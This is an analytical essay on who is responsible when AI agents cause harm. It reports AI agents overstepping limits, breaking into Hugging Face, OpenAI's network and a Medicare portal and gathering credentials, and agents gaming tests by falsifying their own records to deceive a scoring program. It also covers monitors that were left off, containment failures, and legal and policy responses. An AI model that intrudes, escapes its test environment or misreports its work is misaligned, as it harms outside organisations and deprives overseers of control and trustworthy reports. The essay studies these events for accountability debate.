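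The agents' written reasoning, some of which OpenAI later published, is hard to reconcile with Fortune's further suggestion that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and took no part. A third hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Written reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts, but these agents had the information that Hugging Face was off limits.

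The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended then, so it is unclear whether anyone deserves credit. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. An alarm at OpenAI went off only on 19 July, six days after agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it linked its agents to the attack.

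OpenAI mostly blamed itself. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The agents caused an outage in early July, but the managers who dealt with it did not grasp what the earlier signs meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Axios put the same findings more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), writing that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

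Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to follow the humans works well here, since somebody decided to restart the tests and somebody left them unmonitored. But the outside investigators had limited scope to examine what people did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI limited the period they could examine. OpenAI also excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own handling of the affair. The resulting report describes the agents' behaviour in great detail but hardly covers what their managers did. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable.

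### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had the same problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Software that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic described the tests as misconfigured, which implies that whoever set them up was at fault. The tests went back to April, about three months before the disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

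The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones for the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. Tracing motives in this way leads back to the people who designed the training, though critics of machine agency may dislike the word.

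### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began when OpenAI gave a model a task that any customer might have set, researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model could not get the data, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health system, on 18 June. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) reports that the model ran commands there, read internal files and login details, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. The model was working in an internal environment for training and evaluation, so this was not ordinary use either.

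Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It took another 30 days to tell the government. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), it emailed a general address that staff check once a day. The message took several days to reach Australia's cybersecurity centre, and longer to reach the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry in Canberra.

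Albanese called the incident unacceptable and complained about it to Sam Altman and to the United Nations General Assembly. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, which Altman had declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes Kwon as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and had learned to inform people earlier, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

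Nobody at the hearing treated the model as the guilty party. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, told OpenAI that the incident was "utterly unacceptable". The press used the language that critics object to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says that an agent "went 'rogue'" and "infiltrated" the portal, but the article is about what the company did wrong. In this case, vivid language about a machine's agency did not stop journalists or politicians from blaming people.

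This case is a poor basis for generalising. OpenAI had trained the model, chosen its task and run it on its own computers, so there was nobody else to blame. A company that could have blamed a customer or supplier might have been less apologetic.

Some of Kwon's remarks shifted part of the responsibility away from OpenAI. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", and he suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since other people may soon use similar agents to cause breaches on purpose, but it doesn't absolve OpenAI. Calling the breach unsophisticated also counts partly against the company, because if the breach was easy, OpenAI had more reason to expect something like it.

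The Medicare portal incident was one of many. Information Age reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its agents had taken unintended actions. The company was spending over half a million US dollars a day to search for others, using its own AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data. KBC reports that Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving an Australian government website.

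### Does a test count?

Mueller could reply that his statement still holds because he was talking about production systems. The attack on Hugging Face, the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July and the intrusion into the Medicare portal all happened during tests or training. OpenAI's findings offer him some support. After the July attack, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses.

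A large reduction may still leave many incidents. Suppose one run in ten went wrong without the safeguards and one in a thousand with them. If customers set a million equally tempting tasks, about a thousand would go wrong even with the safeguards. Most tasks are nothing like a hacking test, so the real rate in ordinary use is presumably far lower, but a popular product may handle more than a million tasks.

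An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, but GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part and copied some private data to a public page. The product's safeguards therefore matter a great deal, because the model was capable of joining the attack. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more frequent during a training run that helped to produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded them. A company that fails to notice such behavior in training may release a model that has learned it.

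OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in today's most advanced language models, mostly as simple shortcuts such as finding answers on public websites. That makes half of Mueller's statement doubtful even on his own terms. The evidence of scheming is weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, which is covert but far from a secret plan against humanity.

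People have also used AI agents to do harm on purpose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions a ransomware operation in July 2026 that a language model carried out from start to finish. These cases involve systems in ordinary use, but they don't refute Mueller, because the machine did roughly what somebody wanted.

The larger weakness in his statement is the assumption that a test can have no real consequences. A carmaker that tests a car without brakes on a public road can truthfully say that no customer has crashed, even if the car has hit a pedestrian. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments. If that is right, separating testing from production protects a company's customers better than it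 protects everyone else.

### What the agents could and could not do

The agents were far from all-powerful when they escaped their limits. They could not solve their original tasks, which were impossible. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and they got in one another's way. One complained on the message board that other agents were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI writes that the "swarm was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which seems an understatement, since several hundred programs broke into a company for no benefit.

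This shows that a machine can get out of control while being rather bad at what it is trying to do, which is awkward both for people who describe AI as godlike and for people who infer that AI is safe because it is not godlike. The argument that intelligence needs effectors and supply chains holds for the agents' computers and electricity, since OpenAI supplied both and the agents did nothing more once their runs ended. But OpenAI had also tried to deny them an internet connection, and they obtained one, so in the philosophers' terms they used their ability to get themselves an opportunity.

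Omohundro's argument about drives also looks stronger now. Nobody gave the agents the goal of collecting passwords or access to other computers. But according to OpenAI, some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began to acquire access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. The modest goal of passing a test was enough to lead to this behavior. Unlike the hide-and-seek players, these agents came from a company that had tried to restrain them, although it had left several of its best safeguards off.

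The attack also bears on whether AI agents would cooperate with one another or help people keep control. Kraus suggested that some AIs might oppose a dangerous one, while Yudkowsky and Soares expected AIs to side together. Both happened in July. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Kraus's hope depends on agents warning people, but none of those that refused appears to have done so.

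The incident gives little support to the last step of the argument for near-unlimited power. Seven hundred agents with the advantage of surprise compromised one company and part of another, while running in data centres that OpenAI could switch off. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. The incident is evidence of what AI agents can do, but forecasting the next one still requires a judgment about how fast AI will improve.

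### The pauses

OpenAI's response shows that people could still stop the machines once they knew about the problem. The company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the delays were costly. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also stopped some tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

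In September OpenAI paused again. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) connected the decision with agents that had probed American government websites. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that, a few days after the Australian breaches became public, OpenAI also postponed the release of a new model for safety reasons.

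These pauses weaken the excuse that a company has no choice because its competitors will go ahead anyway, since OpenAI did stop for a while. The need for a second pause so soon after the first suggests that the August repairs were not enough. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But agents can do a good deal in half an hour. OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommended in the Omni Test.

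### The defence that the machine did it

Companies have occasionally tried something like the critics' excuse in court. The best-known example involved a very weak machine, a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It said customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction six days after booking the first. The airline refused because its rules, on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

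In the small claims tribunal's decision, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, wrote that the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or heard it from a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. (The decision contains two small errors of addition, which together cost Moffatt $20.)

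Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers took this argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often cite the case as though Air Canada itself had blamed the chatbot. The same argument would have excused the airline if a human clerk had made the mistake, so it relied little on any theory of machine autonomy and not at all on the idea of all-powerful AI.

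The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step. He notes that earlier law had concentrated on automated tools that follow a fixed program, and that the tribunal extended liability to a chatbot's misleading statements. Matthias thought that learning machines would break the link between a tool's behaviour and its owner's liability, but the tribunal held the airline liable without asking how the chatbot worked. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure the information was accurate.

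California has gone further and banned the excuse by statute. The legislature passed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when someone sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system over harm the system allegedly caused. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office called the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

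The law rules out only the defence that the AI acted on its own. The same section allows defendants to use any other defence, including evidence about causation and about whether they could have foreseen the harm. They may also argue that somebody else was more at fault. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program cancels an urgent operation and the patient sues. The hospital could still argue that no careful hospital would have expected such a mistake, or that the company that sold the program was mainly to blame.

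Under AB 316, a defendant can therefore still make Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. But this claim gets weaker with each incident that becomes public. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to persuade a jury that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment, even if it could not have foreseen how the agent would get out.

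The exceptions also address an objection from the bill's opponents. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators added language in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The Assembly had already passed an earlier version by 70 votes to 1.

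The ban may make little difference. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) states that there were no examples of defendants succeeding with this defence. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's, and it repeats a news report that attributed the words about a "separate legal entity" to the airline. The law firm Baker Botts says that some AI developers have tried the defence too. If the defence never works, banning it mainly saves court time. The ban might still matter in future, because judges have so far seen the defence mostly in simple cases, and a lawyer for a company with a far more capable agent could make it sound more plausible.

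Harder cases will involve several companies. Happe and colleagues examine AI agents that security professionals use to look for weaknesses in computer systems. With an older tool, the person running it chose the target and knew roughly what the tool would do. With an agent, one company may have made the language model, another may have built the software around it, and a person with little skill may have typed the instruction. Happe and colleagues argue that moral responsibility becomes diffuse among them. AB 316 stops all three from blaming the machine, but they can still blame one another. The one with the least money for lawyers may end up taking the blame, a danger Elish describes with the phrase "moral crumple zones".

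### From excuses to duties

Australia's government is trying to set out what AI companies should do before a breach occurs. On 10 November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the OpenAI breaches. Companies, which now decide for themselves whether to disclose safety incidents, would have to report them within fixed periods. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that a new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties.

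The review also recommended a new criminal offence of failure to prevent. According to Știrile ProTV, a company would commit the offence if it developed an AI model that engaged in harmful activity and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would close more of the responsibility gap than AB 316 does, because a prosecutor would not have to show that the company had intended or predicted what the model did. Showing that the company had not taken sensible precautions, such as switching on a monitoring system it owned, would be enough.

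None of this was law in November. The government planned to put its AI legislation to parliament in 2027, and Infobae notes that its announcement did not set deadlines or penalties, or define when a model counts as out of control. The missing definition could cause the most trouble. If companies have to report every shortcut a model takes in training, the regulator will get more reports than it can review, but if they can decide which shortcuts matter, they will have much the same discretion as before.

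The United States has taken a gentler approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies specifically promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that resembles the incidents reported over the summer.

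Mueller charges that the picture of all-powerful AI absolves humans. The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its wording contradicts this charge by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (text in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

"Responsible" has two meanings. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers because looking after them is her job, and she is responsible for a drowning if others can hold her to account for it. The accord makes companies responsible only in the first sense. It is voluntary, names no common auditor, and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". A company that polices itself risks little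 by accepting responsibility. The accord does leave open turning its steps into law later.

Its second layer, a team whose only job is to check safeguards, still addresses a real problem. OpenAI's trouble in July came partly from safeguards that existed but were not running, and such a team might have noticed. But the team would help only if it could stop work that the rest of the company wanted to continue.

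### A race between states

Mueller also argues that belief in all-powerful AI encourages a race between states. Talk of a race is common in American policy. As Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recalls, the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan also promised a roadmap for winning.

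On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The order gives existing systems a name that researchers had reserved for a hypothetical one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms between the president and the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

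Talk of a race and talk of superintelligence do appear together, as Mueller would expect, but it is less clear whether one produced the other. The government was talking about a race more than a year before it adopted the new name, although company leaders had been promising godlike AI for even longer. The Action Plan also consisted of near-term measures on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. A government can want to lead in AI for the same reasons it wants to lead in aircraft or microchips, without believing that the winner will rule the world.

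Australia's government, by comparison, dealt with much the same companies and the same alarming news about what agents could do, and it moved towards compulsory reporting and criminal penalties. It wants American AI companies to invest in the country, so it is not hostile to the technology. But it has no company like OpenAI or Google to protect. Its public is also wary of AI. In a survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity. The two governments' different interests explain their different policies at least as well as any difference in how powerful they think AI will become.
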